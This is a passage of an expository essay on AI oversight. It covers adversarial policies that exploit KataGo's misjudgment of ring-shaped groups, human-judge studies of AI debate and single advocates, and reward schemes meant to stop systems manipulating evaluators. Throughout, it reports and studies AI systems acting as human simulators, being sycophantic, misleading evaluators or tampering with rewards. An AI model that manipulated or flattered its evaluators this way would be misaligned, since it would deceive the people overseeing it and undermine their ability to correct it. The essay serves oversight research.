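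### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professionals learned from Go programs by studying their moves. Researchers might instead find an idea inside a program and teach it directly. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had still come to represent many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have.

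They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and its network describes each position it meets with long lists of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they studied. They recorded these numbers along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) and along inferior ones (z⁻). They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

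v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A list of weights that passes this test, called a concept vector, represents something more present in the preferred continuation than in the others. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists could satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets many entries to zero and removes irrelevant information.

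Many of the resulting vectors captured something people already knew, or something that applied to only one position. To find out which were teachable, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that fitted each vector. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

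They next checked whether each remaining concept was new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set of patterns, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes this test is rare in grandmasters' games, though players may have thought of it and rejected it.

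Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not link the names to the scores. Each player worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, with no label or verbal explanation for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

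| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small, and they note that some puzzles may have been harder than others. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves.

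The experiment could have tested that last possibility with a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, but it had no such group. It also scored players by their agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who understood a move got the same credit as one who had learned to guess what AlphaZero would do.

The players' comments give a better idea of what they understood. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen (worth nine points on the usual scale) for a bishop and a knight (worth six together) and still have the better position. Without the black pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever.

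In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was helping to shelter its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The player who studied the concept behind these two puzzles solved none of four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. Grandmasters can play through such a line, so they did not have to trust AlphaZero's choice.

In their comments on the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies instead of using what they had just learned. Unlike AlphaZero, human players are taught to control the center, bring pieces into play and get the king to safety, and these principles influence which ideas they take seriously.

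Some of the experts' disagreement may have been sensible, because human players have limited time and energy and often prefer a slightly weaker move that leaves them fewer chances to go wrong. The best move for AlphaZero may be a poor choice for someone who cannot calculate the follow-up. Similarly, people make errors in the tense positions that Go programs handle well.

### Superhuman programs that really do blunder

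Strong programs can also be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, the program on which Shin's and Cerioli's measurements both depend. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Although amateurs could beat the attackers, they won against KataGo by leading it into positions that it badly misjudged. In the best-known weakness, KataGo rates a large, ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when the group is in danger. Human experts copied the strategy and used it to beat many superhuman programs consistently.

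In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the weakness. KataGo's developers had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

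The additional training worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced, but newly trained attackers defeated all three defenses. One exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Another used the ring-shaped weakness to win 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move (about 64 are enough for superhuman play). A new attacker won 81% of games at a moderate search depth against the version trained through nine rounds of defense, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. The program with the different network was also beaten through the ring-shaped weakness.

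These defenses made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program will probably need significant design changes. No fix appears to have been published since then. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same weakness, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had encountered many examples of the problem without learning the general lesson that an amateur picks up easily.

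KataGo earned its record against opponents who were trying to play well, and that record is weak evidence of how it plays in positions an opponent has chosen to confuse it. Someone who watched one of these games knowing only the record might mistake KataGo's strange move for another move 37. Positions chosen this way are probably rare in professional games, so this weakness casts only slight doubt on the studies that used KataGo to assess human play.

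### A quick result that nobody disputes

When an expert disagrees with a Go program's move, game results can settle the question without either having to persuade the other. The game ends within hours, and nobody disputes the score. If one game is too little evidence, researchers can replay the position with the other move and count the wins over hundreds of games. Developers can also use the result as the reward in training, so a program can learn a move that every expert dislikes.

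Few of the questions people ask AI systems can be settled this way. A patient who follows a system's advice cannot go back and try the other treatment, and economists may still disagree about a tax's effects years after it is introduced. In some subjects, a proof or a calculation can take the place of a final score. A good record on questions with known answers can also justify some trust on the rest, though KataGo shows how badly that trust can fail. But often the evaluator has little evidence except the system's argument. Whether people accept a surprising truth then depends on how they respond to a good argument for something they don't believe.

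## Experiments with evaluators who start out wrong

How much an honest reporter loses when it is rewarded for approval depends on how often its arguments change a mistaken evaluator's mind. Three recent studies help estimate this. Each recorded people's beliefs about questions with known answers before and after they saw an AI's arguments. None trained a model on the evaluators' verdicts, so the studies measure how evaluators respond to arguments, not how a system would adapt to those responses.

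### One advocate or two

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people, each of whom judged one case. The questions were about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example, that humans have developed aircraft that fly faster than sound or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". If one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random.

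Everyone then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true statement about American policy in the 1970s was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who believes that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will naturally prefer the false statement. General and narrower beliefs matched in about two thirds of cases.

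Some participants then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, argued for opposite statements. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The debaters did not know what the judge believed.

| Judges | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
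| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single advocate, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Single advocate, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Single advocate, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Debate corrected 19 of the 54 judges who had chosen the wrong narrower statement and misled 4 of the 38 who had chosen the right one. The single advocate corrected 16 of 39 and misled 18 of 41. Debate's advantage therefore came mainly from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right. About two thirds of the judges who started out wrong in debate were still wrong after a capable model had argued for the truth. The single advocate also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

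The two groups started from different levels, and their final accuracies differed by only about 9 points. The gain among judges with a false general belief was large, but not statistically significant on its own. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having specialists verify them, and at least one that they count as true is debatable, namely that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

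Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges who revised a general belief should do better on the new question, since just picking the better debater wouldn't help them answer it. Afterwards 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to carry over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% achieved on the debated question. But the uncertainty interval for the difference between those two figures runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% is not reliably better than guessing.

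### People with settled views on COVID-19

Judges in that experiment had weak priors, with an average confidence of 58 before the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as two opposed debaters or as a single advocate randomly assigned to the true or the false answer. Judges could ask questions over three rounds. Most judges took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 with two debaters and 448 with a single advocate.

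| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single advocate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |

The abstract reports a 15.2% improvement for mainstream judges, the gap between 71.1% accuracy with debate and 55.9% with a single advocate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because the single advocate misled them more often, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. These results concern COVID-19. In the first version of the study, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change, while the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers both subjects.

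Skeptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so these labels are a poor guide to who was wrong on a particular claim. Someone who trusts masks, for example, may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to the claim shows the effect of a prior belief better, and the percentages that Rahman and colleagues published are enough to work out what happened to judges who began right and to those who began wrong.

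| | Advocate for the truth | Advocate for the falsehood | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken judges who ended up right | 75% | 19% | 45% |
| Correct judges who ended up wrong | 10% | 51% | 15% |

An advocate who told mistaken judges the truth persuaded them in 75% of sessions. When the advocate defended the false answer they already believed, judges kept that answer in 81% of sessions. A human simulator would therefore have scored about 6 points higher than an honest reporter on these questions, a difference that could be due to chance, since the two conditions had 83 and 90 sessions. The gap was 13 points among mainstream judges and almost zero among skeptics. In the earlier example of an evaluator who is wrong on 10 questions in 100, an honest reporter would lose less than one point of reward instead of six. The simulator no longer gets the full reward because some judges change their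 minds even when the advocate agrees with them.

Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted when the advocate disagreed with them, yet judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the advocate opposed them. This willingness to switch helps honest systems correct mistaken judges, but it arose because the judges were easy to persuade whether or not the advocate was right. Overall, they finished on the advocate's side in 73% of sessions, although the advocate was right in only about half.

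Mistaken judges who were more confident at the start were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of those whose initial confidence was below 40, half of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. The rate would probably be even lower for a truth that judges found surprising. Someone who is 70% sure of a false answer still gives the true one a 30% chance, and nobody has run this experiment on claims that judges thought had a 5% chance or less of being true.

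### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models on the same questions. The commercial models started out right between 85% and 93% of the time, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

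Carro and colleagues created mistaken AI judges by writing a false general belief into the model's instructions. When the model was Claude Sonnet 4, debate lowered these judges' accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised the accuracy of judges given a true belief from 91% to 93%. A single advocate had the opposite effect, raising the mistaken judges' accuracy from 11% to 21% and lowering the others' from 92% to 75%. Some models responded better to debate. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief rose from 4%, but only to 20%.

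The judges may have kept their assigned views partly because they were asked to answer from those perspectives, although they were also asked to revise them if the debate gave good enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues got a much better result when they gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how strongly an assigned belief overrides the model's existing knowledge.

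They also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of three or seven. When all three members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched verdicts 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. In uniform panels of three, minority judges who started out right abandoned the correct answer in 26% of cases, while those who started out wrong adopted it in 18%. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

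Lack of confidence does not explain this, because in the panels of three the correct minorities were slightly more confident than the mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false statements may have been more persuasive, or that judges with a false belief may have held to their instructions more firmly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For panels of three, the difference was also not statistically significant after allowing for confidence. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed several models. With seven members, 11% of correct minority judges gave way, while 28% of mistaken ones accepted the correction. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

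For human evaluators, discussion after a debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Carro and colleagues instead grouped individual verdicts in threes and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after. But when most of the group had started with a false general belief, the vote was right only 41.7% of the time even after debate. If a claim surprises most evaluators, the majority can outvote the few who have understood the argument for it.

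### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In both debate studies, the researchers chose the single advocate's side so that over many sessions it would argue for falsehoods about as often as for truths. A system in ordinary use argues for the answer it has reached, and people learn that it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied evaluators in that position. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 questions and wrong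 on 12.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those participants scored 73% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference overall. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research, but would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took that as support. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

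Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would have produced one. Suppose a layperson's search turns up nothing against a correct answer 90% of the time and nothing against a wrong one 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or about 1.13, and confidence should rise from 75% to 77%. In surgery or Lojban, where a layperson may read a contradiction without recognizing it, the ratio would be even closer to 1. Specialists who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested would probably lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

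Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because everyone saw the model's answer before searching, and there is no comparison with what the same people would have concluded without seeing it. Some participants may have searched fairly and come across only the parts of the answer that were true.

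A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more promising. People who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone, and they credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the transcripts from a test of factual knowledge. They found that conversations leading to right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for wrong answers, and that people did best when they had no conversation at all. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

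A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody catches an error. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and would score about 55 alone by guessing the rest from four options. A model that is right 70% of the time on every question scores 70. Together they score 82, because the person gets the 40 right and the model gets 42 of the other 60. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores the same as the model, and the person contributes nothing as an evaluator.

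The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also disappeared on questions about long stories. Participants had no time to read these stories, so they could seldom answer the questions on their own.

### Resistance and deference

Evaluators can fail by rejecting a correct answer because it contradicts their beliefs, or by accepting an answer because the system gave it. In the first case, the reward depends on what the evaluator already believed, so training favors a human simulator, a system that reports what a human would believe instead of what it knows. It also favors sycophancy if the system can see the evaluator's opinion. If evaluators always defer to the system, every answer earns the same reward. Training then favors neither lying nor accuracy, and it will not correct any tendency to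 mislead that the system picked up elsewhere.

Only making evaluators more skeptical reduces deference but increases resistance. In the COVID-19 experiment, when a lone advocate argued for the falsehood, 51% of judges who started out right ended up wrong. Adding an opponent cut that share to 15%. When a lone advocate argued for the truth, 75% of judges who started out wrong ended up right, and adding an opponent cut that share to 45%. Which arrangement works better depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees with the evaluator. If it is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, these rates give 72 correct verdicts with a lone advocate and 49 with a debate. If it is right in only 20, they give 54 and 77. The two arrangements do equally well when the system is right slightly more than half the time. Judges would probably trust an advocate differently if they knew its record, so the figures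 would change, but skepticism would still do more harm with a more accurate system.

Studies that make the advocate wrong half the time therefore make deference look worse, and debate look better, than they would if the system were accurate. Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison, in which the single advocate chooses its own side. They knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model arguing for its preferred answer.

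An aid to checking can make people more reluctant to accept correct answers without making them less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants who had research questions to help them check GPT-4's answers moved toward its answer as much as other participants did when it was wrong, but less than the others when it was right.

To reduce both errors, a method has to help evaluators tell true answers from false ones, not just raise or lower their trust. Carro and colleagues found a modest way to get more reliable verdicts from debates. Confident judges were right more often, so keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. But this discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts, probably including many from judges whom a good argument had only partly persuaded. It would also be unsafe with a single advocate, who raised confidence by 16 points without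 improving average accuracy.

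## Penalizing any change in the evaluator's beliefs

Developers who worry about manipulation could charge an AI system for every belief it changes. They would ask the evaluator how probable an answer seems before and after hearing the system's case, and set

reward = final approval − w × change in belief

Final approval is the probability the evaluator finally assigns to the answer. The change counts as positive whichever way the evaluator moves, and the developers choose the weight w. With w = 1, a system that moves the evaluator's belief in a surprising truth from 5% to 90% earns 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A system that manipulates the evaluator into the same change on a falsehood also earns 0.05. A system that gives a false answer the evaluator already believed at 95%, and still does, earns 0.95.

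| Answer | Belief before and after | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising truth | 5%, then 90% | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Manipulated falsehood | 5%, then 90% | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Falsehood already believed | 95%, then 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

No choice of weight fixes this. The reward depends only on the evaluator's initial and final beliefs, so the surprising truth and the manipulated falsehood always earn the same reward. The falsehood the evaluator already believed earns 0.05 more even without a penalty, and a heavier weight widens the gap. At w = 1, whenever the evaluator moves toward the answer, the final belief cancels out and the reward equals the prior. A system then gains nothing from arguing well and does best by acting as a human simulator. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the honest reporter that changed the evaluator's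 mind four times would drop from 94 points to 90.

The penalty protects evaluators who are right. Suppose an evaluator assigns 95% probability to the correct answer, but a skilled system could persuade them to assign 99% to a rival answer. Without a penalty, the falsehood earns 0.99 and the truth 0.95. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the falsehood earns 0.943, while the truth still earns 0.95. But the penalty protects mistaken beliefs just as well, so it does more harm as systems come to know more than their evaluators.

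It also requires measuring more than whether the evaluator accepted the answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a user study, finds that people may strengthen or weaken a belief without switching sides, and proposes measuring the direction and size of the shift. That would show, for example, that a system had raised an evaluator's confidence in a false belief from 60% to 95%, but not that the belief was false.

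### Penalizing only moves toward falsehood

An obvious refinement is to penalize the system only when the evaluator's belief moves away from the truth. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a rule, called epistemic integrity, in *Constructive Alignment*. It applies to the factual beliefs that shape what people want, and requires that the expected error in those beliefs never grow from one step to the next. For forecasts, one measure of error they suggest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Raising the evaluator's probability for the surprising truth from 5% to 90% cuts the error from 0.90 to 0.01. The same increase for a falsehood raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.81.

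This rule separates the two cases perfectly, but only if somebody knows which claim is true. Developers who know that can reward the correct answer directly. The rule might still help, because it also covers other beliefs the system changes along the way, such as belief in a false reason it gives for a right answer.

Kanwal and Tran measure error against "an appropriate evidential standard" and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. They list the choice of standard as an open question. If expert opinion had been the standard in March 2016, a system that convinced someone that AlphaGo's move 37 was good would have counted as increasing that person's error.

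### Freezing the evaluator's earlier opinion

Developers could instead save a copy of the evaluator's opinion before the system gives any answers, and score every answer against that copy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a similar solution for agents that might tamper with their own reward function. The agent simulates the results of different plans and scores them all with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a plan that would alter the function.

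Scoring answers with a frozen copy of the evaluator removes the gain from influencing the evaluator. Like the penalty at w = 1, it gives the surprising truth 0.05, the manipulated falsehood 0.05 and the falsehood already believed 0.95. The two methods differ when the evaluator becomes less confident. If a system admits weaknesses in its answer and the evaluator's confidence drops from 95% to 60%, the frozen copy still gives 0.95, while the penalty gives 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Freezing therefore does less to discourage a system from admitting weaknesses.

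The reward model in ordinary RLHF also stays fixed while the language model trains against it. But it scores the whole answer, including the argument, so a persuasive argument can still raise the score, which can't happen when the score comes from a frozen opinion.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when a system serves a person's earlier views. It models situations in which an AI's actions change both the world and a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if they convert him, he will always want more. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment converts him, because the first step loses 100 points and each later step gains 100.

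Scoring by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he isn't a conspiracy theorist to begin with. If he is, the same rule rewards the AI for keeping him that way and for drawing him back if he drifts away, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. The rule would likewise reward the AI for preserving an evaluator's initial false belief. Updating the frozen copy occasionally would account for what the evaluator had learned elsewhere, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a person whose views are locked in may express them again at the next update.

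"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. If the AI must leave preferences exactly as they would have developed without it, inaction is the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples.

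One proposal by Carroll and colleagues allows influence only if it leads to results at least as good as inaction, judged from every state of mind the person might reach. Those states include an evaluator's current disbelief in a surprising truth, so that disbelief could block the answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about being changed. This limitation matters because many people would want a system to correct them when they are wrong, even though they can't say in advance when that will be.

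### Ignoring reward that flows through belief

Freezing is a special case of a more general method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be and deliberate interference could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

Their diagram has an arrow from the agent's action to the delicate part of the situation, Z, and another to the rest, S. Arrows then run from both Z and S to the reward. The agent can have an incentive to control Z only if a path of arrows leads from the action through Z to the reward. To remove the incentive, developers calculate the reward as if the action had no effect on Z:

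reward = R(S after the action, Z after a default action)

The default might be doing nothing, or following some policy that the developers trust.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the calculation treats the person as still standing there after a push, pushing gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

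The system's output affects the reward through its answer, which determines the claim the evaluator rates, and through its argument, which changes the rating. Treating the evaluator's belief as delicate removes the second path. The reward then depends only on the evaluator's prior belief in the chosen answer, so the surprising truth earns 0.05 again. The evaluator may still learn from the argument, but training doesn't reward a clear explanation more than a misleading one, even when the system's task is to inform someone.

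To limit an AI's influence on students' preferences, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor's. A similar default for beliefs would score each answer by what the evaluator would think after a lesson from a good tutor. This would reward truths that tutors already teach, but a discovery no tutor knows about would still earn only 0.05.

Developers could also allow changes in the evaluator's belief in the claim and treat only something narrower as delicate, such as how much the evaluator likes the system. A related method, *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, and ignores later rewards. According to its main theorem, an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state and rewards, but not later ones. The agent therefore gains nothing by flattering an evaluator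 today to get an easier verdict tomorrow, but it still gains by misleading them about today's answer or by honestly persuading them.

Looking only one step ahead can even encourage some kinds of deception. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first but makes people trust the source less over time. A system that takes later rewards into account has a reason to avoid clickbait.

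*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes a method for reducing sycophancy by separating kinds of influence inside a language model. The method compares the model's report with what it would have reported without pressure from the user, and is meant to make the model ignore pressure, phrasing and prestige while still responding to evidence. Developers might use something similar to make an AI evaluator's verdicts harder to manipulate. They cannot edit a human evaluator's internal activity, and for both human and AI evaluators they must decide which influences count as evidence.

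Path-specific objectives also have practical limits. In problems with more than one step, developers generally cannot tell from experiments alone how much of an effect flowed through one path, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Beliefs are hard to observe. A system with no incentive to change a belief may still change it by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method is safe only when such side effects are unlikely to be harmful.

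### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened in the world.

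With a suitable scoring rule, such as 1 minus the squared error, the oracle does best by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose an oracle estimates that a drug trial has a 90% chance of success and the evaluator estimates 5%. Reporting 90% scores 0.91 on average, while repeating the evaluator's 5% scores about 0.19. Unlike the other methods, this one properly rewards the surprising truth, because the score doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion.

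An oracle scored on answers that stay hidden needs a later source of truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. In those cases, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might then base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's answer. The outcome may also take too long to arrive, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of advice on keeping the climate healthy for 100 years. They describe debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, as a way to reward answers without waiting for the outcome, but debate again rewards a system for convincing a judge.

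The oracle's answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and investors saw a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for the ones people read. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of answers people read could predict 10.5 for the same company, and the company would then make 10.5.

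A warning is more useful when it describes what would happen if nobody heard it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help prevent those risks. It describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to explain itself, since it gets no reward when people read its answer. An evaluator whose initial estimate is 5% sees the oracle's answer of 90% and must decide whether to trust it. A long record of accurate forecasts on similar questions could justify that trust. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts answers to a short list, such as yes or no. This gives the oracle little opportunity to manipulate the evaluator, but it also prevents the oracle from presenting evidence.

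*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole of training. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would use a fixed set of data to estimate the probability of statements. Nothing that happened after people read a prediction would affect the training that produced it.

The data would record most text only as evidence that somebody made a claim, so asking whether a claim is true would differ from asking what people say about it. In principle, the system could assign 90% probability to a claim that most people in its data reject, if that best explained the evidence. It could also list the statements behind its estimate. Training would select these for how well they support accurate predictions, not for how convincing they sound. They might be sound and still fail to persuade an evaluator, as the decision tree failed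 to persuade Erdős.

This proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-labeling step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They assume that a claim's truth will usually help explain why people made it, and they acknowledge that they only partly solve the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Their guarantees are relative to the best estimate the system's data support, which may be wrong.

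### Recommenders, tutors and changing tastes

These methods suit tasks that a system can do well without changing anyone's mind. A recommender system can find articles that people already want to read, and their earlier tastes are not mistakes to correct. Its designers also don't have to decide which tastes are best in order to avoid rewarding it for changing them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw and were more likely to return after good recommendations. Ordinary training therefore rewarded systems that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated tastes as delicate but let systems build loyalty through good recommendations. They scored systems as if tastes had stayed the same, had changed under random recommendations,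 or had followed a simple rule that made each user's favorite topic slightly more popular.

All three versions slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. None stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The users were simulated, so the result shows that the method can work when developers know how tastes change, but they seldom know this about real people.

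The approach could also suit a trading system that the law forbids from manipulating prices, another of Farquhar and colleagues' examples. It suits tutoring and therapy poorly because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the main purpose of such systems may be to change the person.

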